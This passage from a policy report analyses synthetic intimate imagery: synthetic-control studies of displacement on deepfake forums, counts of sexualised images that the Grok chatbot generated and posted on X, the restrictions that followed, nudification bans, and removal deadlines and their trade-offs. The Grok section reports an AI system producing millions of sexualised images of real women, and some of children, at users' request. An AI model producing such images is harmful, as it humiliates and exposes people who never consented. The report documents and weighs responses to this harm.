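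Posting might have been rising or falling anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore used synthetic control. For each site, they found a weighted mixture of other pornographic categories whose weekly post numbers had followed those of the deepfake category before the events. They then used this mixture to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been afterwards if the events had had no effect.

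For example, suppose the best mixture is 60% of one category and 40% of another. If those categories later get 1,000 and 500 posts in a week, the expected number of deepfake posts is 800. If the actual number is 1,100, the gap is +300.

| Site and category | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
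| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The researchers calculated the p-values by repeating the analysis for each of the other categories, as if the events had been aimed at it. On Website A, the deepfake category departed from its expected path more than any other. With 27 categories, that gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. The 4chan board also ranked first, but with only ten boards to compare, the p-value could not be lower than 0.1.

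The gap on Website A adds up to about 17,000 extra posts over the 23 weeks after the House vote, compared with about 75,000 posts in that category during the whole study. The posts on 4chan were mostly requests rather than finished pictures. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for synthetic intimate imagery, and most of the people targeted seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, wives, co-workers and classmates.

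#### Displacement or growth?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity to other sites. They point to a similar pattern in 2018, when two large sex-advertising sites closed and offshore sites gained advertisements and visitors within months.

The size of the increase suggests that displacement is only part of the explanation. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. Unless MrDeepfakes was far busier than average before it closed, its former users can't account for most of that gain. Image generators that are better and easier to use could also have increased posting. The synthetic control can't remove their effect, because other pornographic categories depend much less on these tools.

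The timing on Website A also fits this explanation. Its deepfake category began to pull ahead in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British compliance deadline on 16 March. When they repeated the analysis with that date, they found a similar gap of 763 posts a week. This makes it more likely that the increase was real, but doesn't identify its cause.

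The results for the other two sites also have weaknesses. On Website B, users choose the labels, so some of the increase in "AI-generated" posts could come from people switching from the "celebrities" label. On 4chan, an unrelated incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote, and posting on the request board didn't return to its earlier trend until about 19 May. The 11-day outage may therefore have reduced requests there for several weeks, although people could have made them elsewhere.

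The study also counts new posts, not views. Closing a site takes its whole archive offline, which can matter a great deal to the people depicted in it. If a woman's forged video was only on MrDeepfakes, the closure ended its public exposure, even though people kept posting forgeries of other women elsewhere. The video could still return if someone had saved a copy.

The data end in September 2025, about eight months before US platforms had to remove reported images within 48 hours. They may show how users responded to the prospect of the law, but not to its enforcement.

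### How forum users respond to regulation

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. Many participants knew about the laws but weren't worried about them. Some moved their most extreme material to private encrypted groups, partly because they believed the law didn't apply there.

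When users move from a public thread to a private group, fewer people may see a picture because the audience is usually smaller, but the picture also becomes harder to find and remove.

In May 2025 a large public repository of image-generation models removed those that imitated real people. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of tools and related resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, which they interpret as possible displacement. The link is uncertain because their data begin in June, so they can't compare the rise with levels before the removal.

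The same study offers some evidence that restricting easy tools could help. Only 62 of 17,702 requests for pictures on 4chan, or 0.4%, received a reply that contained a picture or a resource. Software labelled the posts and may have missed some replies, but people who can't make forgeries themselves seem unlikely to get them by asking on the forum. Some users do learn to make them, however. Of 172 named users who posted generated content, 71 had first taken part in other ways. A restriction may therefore stop casual users but only delay the most determined.

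### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Grok made and shared a forgery in a single step. A user could reply to a woman's photo on X and ask Grok to change her clothes, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same conversation.

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Using data from the analytics company Tweet Binder, Conger and colleagues counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The hourly average rose from about 1,400 to more than 20,000.

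#### How many images were sexualised?

Four estimates used different periods and definitions. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images without filtering them by subject and used an AI model to identify people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.

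The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images. It counted images as sexualised if they showed sexual positions, revealing clothing, including swimwear, or fluids intended to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualised. The centre scaled this result up to Grok's full output of about 4.6 million images. The fourth estimate comes from a 24-hour analysis by researcher Genevieve Oh, which Futurism lists under 7 January. TechSpot reports that she found 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, and puts the number of undressing images in the thousands per hour.

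| Estimate | Period | Who counts | Share of images | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | – | – |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Women | At least 41% | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Women, men and children | 65% | 3.0 million | 11,400 |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | – | 85% | – | Thousands |

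The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million are closer than they look. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Applying that share to the centre's total gives about 2.4 million images of women, which is 600,000 more than the lower estimate. The centre's two extra days explain roughly 100,000 of that difference. The rest probably comes from its broader definition and from the deliberately cautious count by Conger and colleagues. Random sampling error matters much less, at about 30,000 images either way for the centre's total.

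Bouchaud's figures also imply that about 43% of all images showed women in minimal attire, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. A range of 1.8 to 2.4 million sexualised images of women is therefore more useful than the largest headline number. The centre's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

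None of these estimates counted only nonconsensual images. Most of the images were probably made without consent, since 95% of the messages mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them to someone else's post. Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed recognised public figures.

The estimates also don't include views. If the 3 million images averaged ten views each, they would have 30 million views in total, fewer than The Verge reported for the most-viewed Taylor Swift post. But those views would be spread over many more victims, and some victims' acquaintances would see the picture directly beneath the original photo.

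Grok produced about 17,400 images an hour during the period the centre studied, so human review could hardly have kept up. If a moderator needs 30 seconds per image, checking them all would have required 145 people on duty day and night. Hash matching would have helped little, because each image was new. Most of the content was still available when Bouchaud collected the data on 2 January. The company could, however, stop Grok from making the images.

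#### What changed after the restrictions

X restricted Grok in two stages. On 8 January, it limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users, according to Conger and colleagues. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that people could still generate pictures in the separate Grok app without a subscription. On 14 January, X promised to stop Grok from undressing real people, according to Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

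AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides the best comparison because it uses the same measure before and after. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January. Most of that drop must have come before or around the second announcement, so X may have added safeguards before announcing them. Paying users may also have requested different images.

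The number of images fell too, though none of these reports gives a count for the following weeks. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the first restriction and made virtually all of them afterwards. If they continued at the same rate and nobody subscribed to regain access, total output would have fallen by 78%. Because the share of images showing minimal attire also dropped from 53% to 10%, the number of such images would have fallen by about 96%. Some of the decline might have happened anyway as the novelty wore off.

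The abuse did not stop. Between 19 February and 27 March, Fontana and colleagues found synthetic intimate imagery in 3.05% of about 50,000 conversations with Grok-generated images, or 2.94% when they excluded requests from users who claimed to be the person in the picture. The daily share was usually in the low single digits but once exceeded 6%.

Fontana and colleagues used a much stricter definition, so their 3% doesn't show a fall from 65%. They counted a conversation only if the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had produced it. They also couldn't retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed for breaking its rules.

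Their data also suggest that Grok was making fewer images. Only 2.5% of the 2 million conversations they collected included a Grok-generated image, whereas at least a quarter of the messages to Grok in Bouchaud's December sample requested one. The comparison is rough because the first figure is based on images and the second on requests.

#### Did the activity move elsewhere?

The restrictions left Grok's own app and website largely open, and people could still make sexualised images of individuals there on 20 January. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, often far more explicit than the pictures on X.

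Other people don't see a picture made in a private app until someone shares it. The move from public replies to the app may therefore have reduced views even if people made as many pictures as before. But a user can save a more explicit forgery from the app and post it on another site, and none of these studies measured how often that happened. If the restrictions blocked 96% of sexualised images, but people made half of the blocked images elsewhere and posted them to equally large audiences, the net reduction would be 48%.

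### Bans on nudification tools

A legal ban can cover many generators at once, so users have fewer alternatives. The European Union's ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers the sale and use of AI systems that make realistic material showing, without explicit consent, an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities (wording quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

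The ban also affects general-purpose image generators. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such material, such as abuse detection. This requirement is closer to the changes X made to Grok than to closing a site, because the tool can stay available for other uses.

Minnesota's ban, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bars website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

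xAI sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts speech protected by the US Constitution. On 4 September a district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question.

On 2 October, a federal appeals court put Minnesota's law barring "nudified" photos on hold while the case continues. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI says its image tool already has "rigorous protections", and that it has begun suing users it accuses of evading them. Minnesota says it passed the law to combat the large amount of child sexual abuse material that such products generate.

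Both bans may miss much of what people asked Grok to make. In the sample Fontana and colleagues studied, the most common request, made in 60% of cases, was to make the person's clothes more revealing, for example by undoing the top buttons of a shirt. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini can humiliate her without showing an intimate body part or a sexual act.

There is no good evidence yet that either ban has reduced the number of images. The EU ban has applied for only a few days. Minnesota's was in force for two months, and the state's residents could still see forgeries made elsewhere. Repeating AI Forensics' sampling of public images would help show whether the EU ban works on X. To judge its effect on private apps, researchers would need usage records from the companies that run them.

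## What deadlines does the law set, and what does speed cost in wrongful removals?

The United States gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after they receive a valid request. Britain has passed a law with the same limit, and India allows two hours. These deadlines start with a complaint, so they don't limit how long an image can stay up before somebody reports it. Critics expect hurried platforms to also remove lawful pictures, but there are no good figures yet on how often that happens.

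### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The removal rules in the TAKE IT DOWN Act have applied to platforms since 19 May 2026. The person in the picture can request its removal, or authorise someone else to do so. Under the text passed by the U.S. Congress, a valid request must contain four things in writing:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
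- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform decide
- contact details

The list doesn't include an identity document, which X's form for non-consensual nudity demanded in 2024, or proof that a forged picture is fake.

The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving the request. In the same period it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". Victims do not have to report the duplicates themselves, according to guidance from the FTC, which enforces these rules. The law firm Orrick notes in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that it is still unclear what counts as a reasonable effort. A cropped copy is not literally identical, so a platform that left one up might argue that it had complied.

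The rules cover websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. They exclude email and broadband providers. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, ignoring 100 could cost a platform about $5.3 million.

#### Enforcement up to December 2026

The FTC started by sending letters in the week before the deadline, when its chairman reminded 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, of their obligations. On 20 May it sent letters warning 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that they appeared to have no process for requesting removal, but these warnings did not concern late removals.

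The FTC doesn't appear to have sued any platform under the removal rules by early December, so the 48-hour limit remains largely untested in court. It also doesn't appear to have published the number of complaints it has received. The agency was still teaching people about the law, and *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) announces an FTC event for librarians that month.

Criminal prosecutors have achieved more, though against individuals. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and violent threats. The Act's maximum for publishing an image is two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor, so the sentence must also reflect other charges or several counts. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes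 a federal warrant to seize two domains used to publish forgeries. A seizure can take a whole site offline at once, but it usually comes too late to prevent the first views.

### Deadlines in other countries

Britain's 48-hour rule is part of the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. The rule covers search engines as well as platforms. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the rule also covers content that is "substantially the same" as the reported picture, which should include most cropped or compressed copies.

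The British rule is looser in that it requires proportionate systems and processes designed to meet the limit, so a single late removal is not necessarily a breach. A company that fails in this duty could be fined up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue or have its service blocked in the UK, according to the UK government's *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours*. The published text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) marks some provisions as "prospective", meaning not yet in force, and the 48-hour duty may be among them.

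Platforms in India must now remove non-consensual intimate imagery within two hours of a complaint, down from 24, according to Telecomlive's *Just two hours* (2026). The separate limit for acting on government or court orders fell from 36 hours to three, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Both limits took effect on 20 February 2026, as Aryan reports in *Govt toughens rules on AI content, mandates 3-hour takedown timeline*.

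The other laws in the table below leave more room for judgement. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that learns of illegal content, including through a sufficiently clear notice, can lose its protection from liability if it doesn't act "expeditiously".

| Place | Time allowed | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 48 hours | The platform receives a valid request |
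| United Kingdom | 48 hours | The platform receives a report |
| India | 2 hours | The platform receives a complaint |
| European Union | "Expeditiously" | The platform learns of the illegal content, often from a notice |
| Australia | 24 hours, or longer if the regulator allows | The regulator gives the platform a removal notice |
| South Korea | "Without delay" | The platform learns of the image, for example from a report |

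Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 gives platforms less time to remove an image than American law does, but the 24-hour limit starts only after the eSafety Commissioner has considered the case and ordered removal. If the Commissioner takes two days and the platform uses its full 24 hours, the image comes down three days after the victim complained. Because someone outside the platform checks the complaint before any legal deadline applies, this process should prevent many false reports from succeeding.

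Two earlier European laws set 24-hour deadlines. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove "manifestly" unlawful content, and generally seven days for less obvious cases. The Digital Services Act largely replaced it in 2024. France's Avia law would have required platforms to remove reported hate speech and some other illegal content within 24 hours. The Constitutional Council struck down that requirement in June 2020, partly because it would have encouraged platforms to remove lawful posts.

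### Days that no deadline covers

If a woman reports a forged picture three days after it is posted and the platform uses its full 48 hours, the picture is up for five days. Under India's two-hour limit, it would be up for three days and two hours, so a 96% shorter deadline reduces its time online by only 38%.

The shorter limit achieves much more if the victim reports early. The next table uses the Hawkes model with the values from the climate example. It assumes that she reports every copy the same length of time after it is posted, and that the platform takes all the time allowed.

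| Each copy reported after | Share of posts prevented, 48-hour limit | Share of posts prevented, 2-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 25% | 39% |
| 3 days | 21% | 24% |

Early reports depend on somebody telling the victim that the images exist. IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* describes a woman called Jodie, who learned of AI-made sexual images of herself from an anonymous email. A removal deadline that starts with the victim's report could not have started before she opened that email.

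Many large platforms say they typically act within a day of a notice, so a 48-hour limit may change little for ordinary reports. Its main benefit may be forcing platforms to deal with complaints they would otherwise ignore, such as the nudity reports that Qiwei and colleagues sent to X in 2024. If X had removed those pictures within 48 hours, they would have come down at least 19 days sooner.

American and British law both require platforms to act faster than the fixed limit where possible, but this will be harder to enforce than the limit itself. A regulator can easily see that a platform took 50 hours, but to show that one that took 40 hours could have taken ten, it must know about the platform's staff, software and backlog.

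Very short limits are also expensive for small services. A forum that receives one report a week can meet a 48-hour limit by checking its inbox every day. With a two-hour limit, a person or software must be ready at all times. Staffing all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each. Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* warns that India's timeline may raise barriers for smaller platforms and lead to opaque censorship, although it may also curb irreversible harm.

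### Why critics expect wrongful removals

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that the US law creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. A platform that misses the deadline risks a large fine, but the law protects it from claims over removing a lawful picture if it acted in good faith and the facts or circumstances made the publication appear unlawful.

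As a rough illustration of the incentive, suppose a lawful post is worth $1 to a platform and one missed deadline in a thousand leads to the full penalty. Ignoring a valid request would then cost about $53 on average. The platform would save money by removing any reported post with more than about a 2% chance of being abusive, even though a post just above that threshold would have about a 98% chance of being lawful.

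The law firm WilmerHale advises companies that the good-faith protection "supports prompt action in close cases". But American platforms were already largely free to remove lawful posts, so the penalty probably does more than the protection to encourage excessive removal.

The Act also has no penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the picture no right of appeal. US copyright law has both a penalty for knowingly false claims and a procedure for contesting a removal, yet people still abuse it. Butler (2026) argues in *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth* that politicians use copyright complaints to remove critical news from search results.

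Pfefferkorn fears that people will use the new rules against trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech the administration dislikes. President Trump encouraged the fear about political speech when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". She also expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X. There are no known lawsuits so far, so there is little evidence for or against that prediction.

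The Act's wording gives some support to the concern about political speech. To convict someone of publishing an intimate image of an adult, a prosecutor must show that its content is not a matter of public concern, but the removal rules have no such condition. If a newspaper posted a blurred intimate photograph as evidence of a politician's misconduct, the politician could request its removal even if publishing it was not a crime. The platform would then have two days to decide whether the rules covered it.

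*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship" but accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious and gendered harm. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to remove such images without making it easy to suppress lawful ones.

### How strong are the replies?

One reply is that intimate imagery is easier to recognise than most illegal content. A moderator may need to understand a long argument to judge an alleged threat or piece of hate speech, but can often see at once whether an image is intimate. Even under a short deadline, moderators should be able to reject a false report against an image of a fully clothed speaker at a rally.

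That answers only part of the objection, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented to its posting. If a harasser claims to represent a sex worker and reports a picture she posted herself, the nudity is real and only the claim that she didn't consent is false. The platform could contact her through the account that posted it, but she may be asleep or travelling when a two-hour deadline expires.

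British law more explicitly allows platforms to reject such a report. The removal duty doesn't apply if the platform considers that the picture is not a non-consensual intimate image, or that the person reporting it is neither the subject nor acting for them. Ministers can also add requirements for reports, such as particular evidence, if people misuse the system. Requiring more evidence would make false reports harder to file, but it would also slow down victims who can't easily provide it.

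A stronger reply is that a platform can restore a wrongly removed picture but can't undo views of an abusive one. Someone whose lawful picture is removed usually loses some time and audience, while a victim can't make a colleague forget seeing the abusive picture. But wrongful removal does more harm when timing matters. Restoring a campaign post after an election is of little use, and a performer may lose most of a new picture's sales if it is down for its first two days.

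Restoring a wrongly removed picture also depends on the person who posted it finding out and having a way to object. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain most removals to the user and, unless they are small, to offer an internal complaint procedure. The American removal rules require neither, but Orrick advises platforms to notify both the person who requested removal and the person who posted the picture.

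The critics' objections apply more strongly to how US law handles mistakes than to its 48-hour limit. Congress could penalise knowingly false requests and require platforms to tell users about removals and hear appeals, without giving platforms more time. A two-hour limit is harder to defend unless platforms are allowed to hide a picture first and reach a final decision later.

### What is known about error rates

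There are no published error rates for removals under the new American, British or Indian deadlines. Counting complaints to the FTC about slow platforms wouldn't provide them, because those complaints come from people whose pictures stayed up, and critics are worried about the removal of lawful pictures.

In the 2024 test on X, the copyright complaints that succeeded were in the names of women who did not exist, so a platform facing a legal obligation can accept an invented identity. But the researchers did not test false complaints against real people, and the result can't show how often such complaints occur or succeed.

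The share of removals that platforms reverse on appeal would be a poor measure of how many were wrongful. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 pictures, 50 of them lawful. If only ten of the people who posted those 50 appeal and eight succeed, the platform reverses 0.8% of its removals, although 5% were wrong. People may not appeal because they never received a notice, don't expect a fair hearing or don't want to send identification with a nude picture.

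A better method would be to randomly sample removed pictures and contact both the person who posted each one and the person who reported it. Independent reviewers could then check identity and consent with more time than the original moderators had. They would also need to sample rejected reports, because a platform can reduce wrongful removals to zero by rejecting every report.

### When should a platform hide a picture before reviewing it?

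Whether a platform should hide a reported picture during review depends on what would happen in that time. It should hide the picture if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where:

- p is the probability that the report is valid
- H is the harm from the views an abusive picture would get during the review
- C is the cost of hiding a lawful picture for the same period

For example, if the harm and the cost are equal, the platform should hide the picture when the report is more likely than not to be valid. If the harm is nine times the cost, a probability above 10% is enough. In general, the threshold is

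p > C/(H + C)

A large expected audience increases the harm if the picture is abusive, but also the number of people who miss it if it is lawful, so it doesn't automatically favour hiding the picture. If both effects were exactly proportional to views, the threshold for hiding would be the same for a viral post as for one that few people see. In practice, a wrongful removal also causes harms that don't depend on audience size, such as the time and distress of an appeal.

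#### One viral post and one dormant post

Suppose a full review takes ten hours. One reported picture is getting 1,000 views an hour, while another, on an old page, gets one view every five hours. Each view of an abusive picture causes one unit of harm. Each missed view of a lawful picture causes 0.1 units, and each wrongful removal causes a further 20. These values are invented, and a real viral post would gain views less steadily.

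| | Viral post | Dormant post |
|---|---|---|
| Views expected during a 10-hour review | 10,000 | 2 |
| Harm if the report is valid (H) | 10,000 | 2 |
| Cost of hiding if the report is false (C) | 1,020 | 20.2 |
| Hide at once if p is above | 9% | 91% |
| Views if removal takes 48 hours | 48,000 | About 10 |
| Views if removal takes 2 hours | 2,000 | Fewer than 1 |

If each report has a 50% chance of being valid, the platform should hide the viral post immediately and leave the dormant one up during review. A 48-hour limit is far too long for the viral post, but a two-hour limit would rush the decision on the dormant one to prevent about nine views.

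Different values can change these answers a great deal. If the dormant page appears in searches for the victim's name, the next two viewers might include a prospective employer. At 100 units of harm per view, H rises to 200 and the threshold falls from 91% to 9%, the same as for the viral post. If the viral post is a political picture days before an election, each missed view might do as much harm as a view of an abusive picture, which raises the threshold for hiding the post from 9% to 50%.

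False reports also affect the rule by lowering p. In the viral example, hiding stops being worthwhile once false reports outnumber valid ones by more than about ten to one. Safeguards such as giving more weight to reports from recognised helplines keep p higher.

The same reasoning applies to the order in which moderators read reports. Suppose one moderator needs five minutes per report, and 100 reports about dormant posts arrive just before one about the viral post. Reading them in order leaves the viral post up for more than eight hours, during which it gets about 8,300 views. Reading the report about the viral post first delays each of the others by five minutes and allows fewer than two extra views in total. Either order can meet a 48-hour limit, so the deadline gives the platform no reason to put the viral post first.

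A law could instead require platforms to hide fast-spreading pictures within an hour or so of a credible report, and allow 48 hours for the final decision. Germany's former law similarly distinguished obvious from difficult cases, but by how clearly the content was illegal rather than how quickly it was spreading. For such a rule to work, platforms would also need a reason to restore lawful pictures. Under the US law, a platform risks a penalty if it restores a picture by mistake, but usually risks nothing if it leaves a lawful one hidden.
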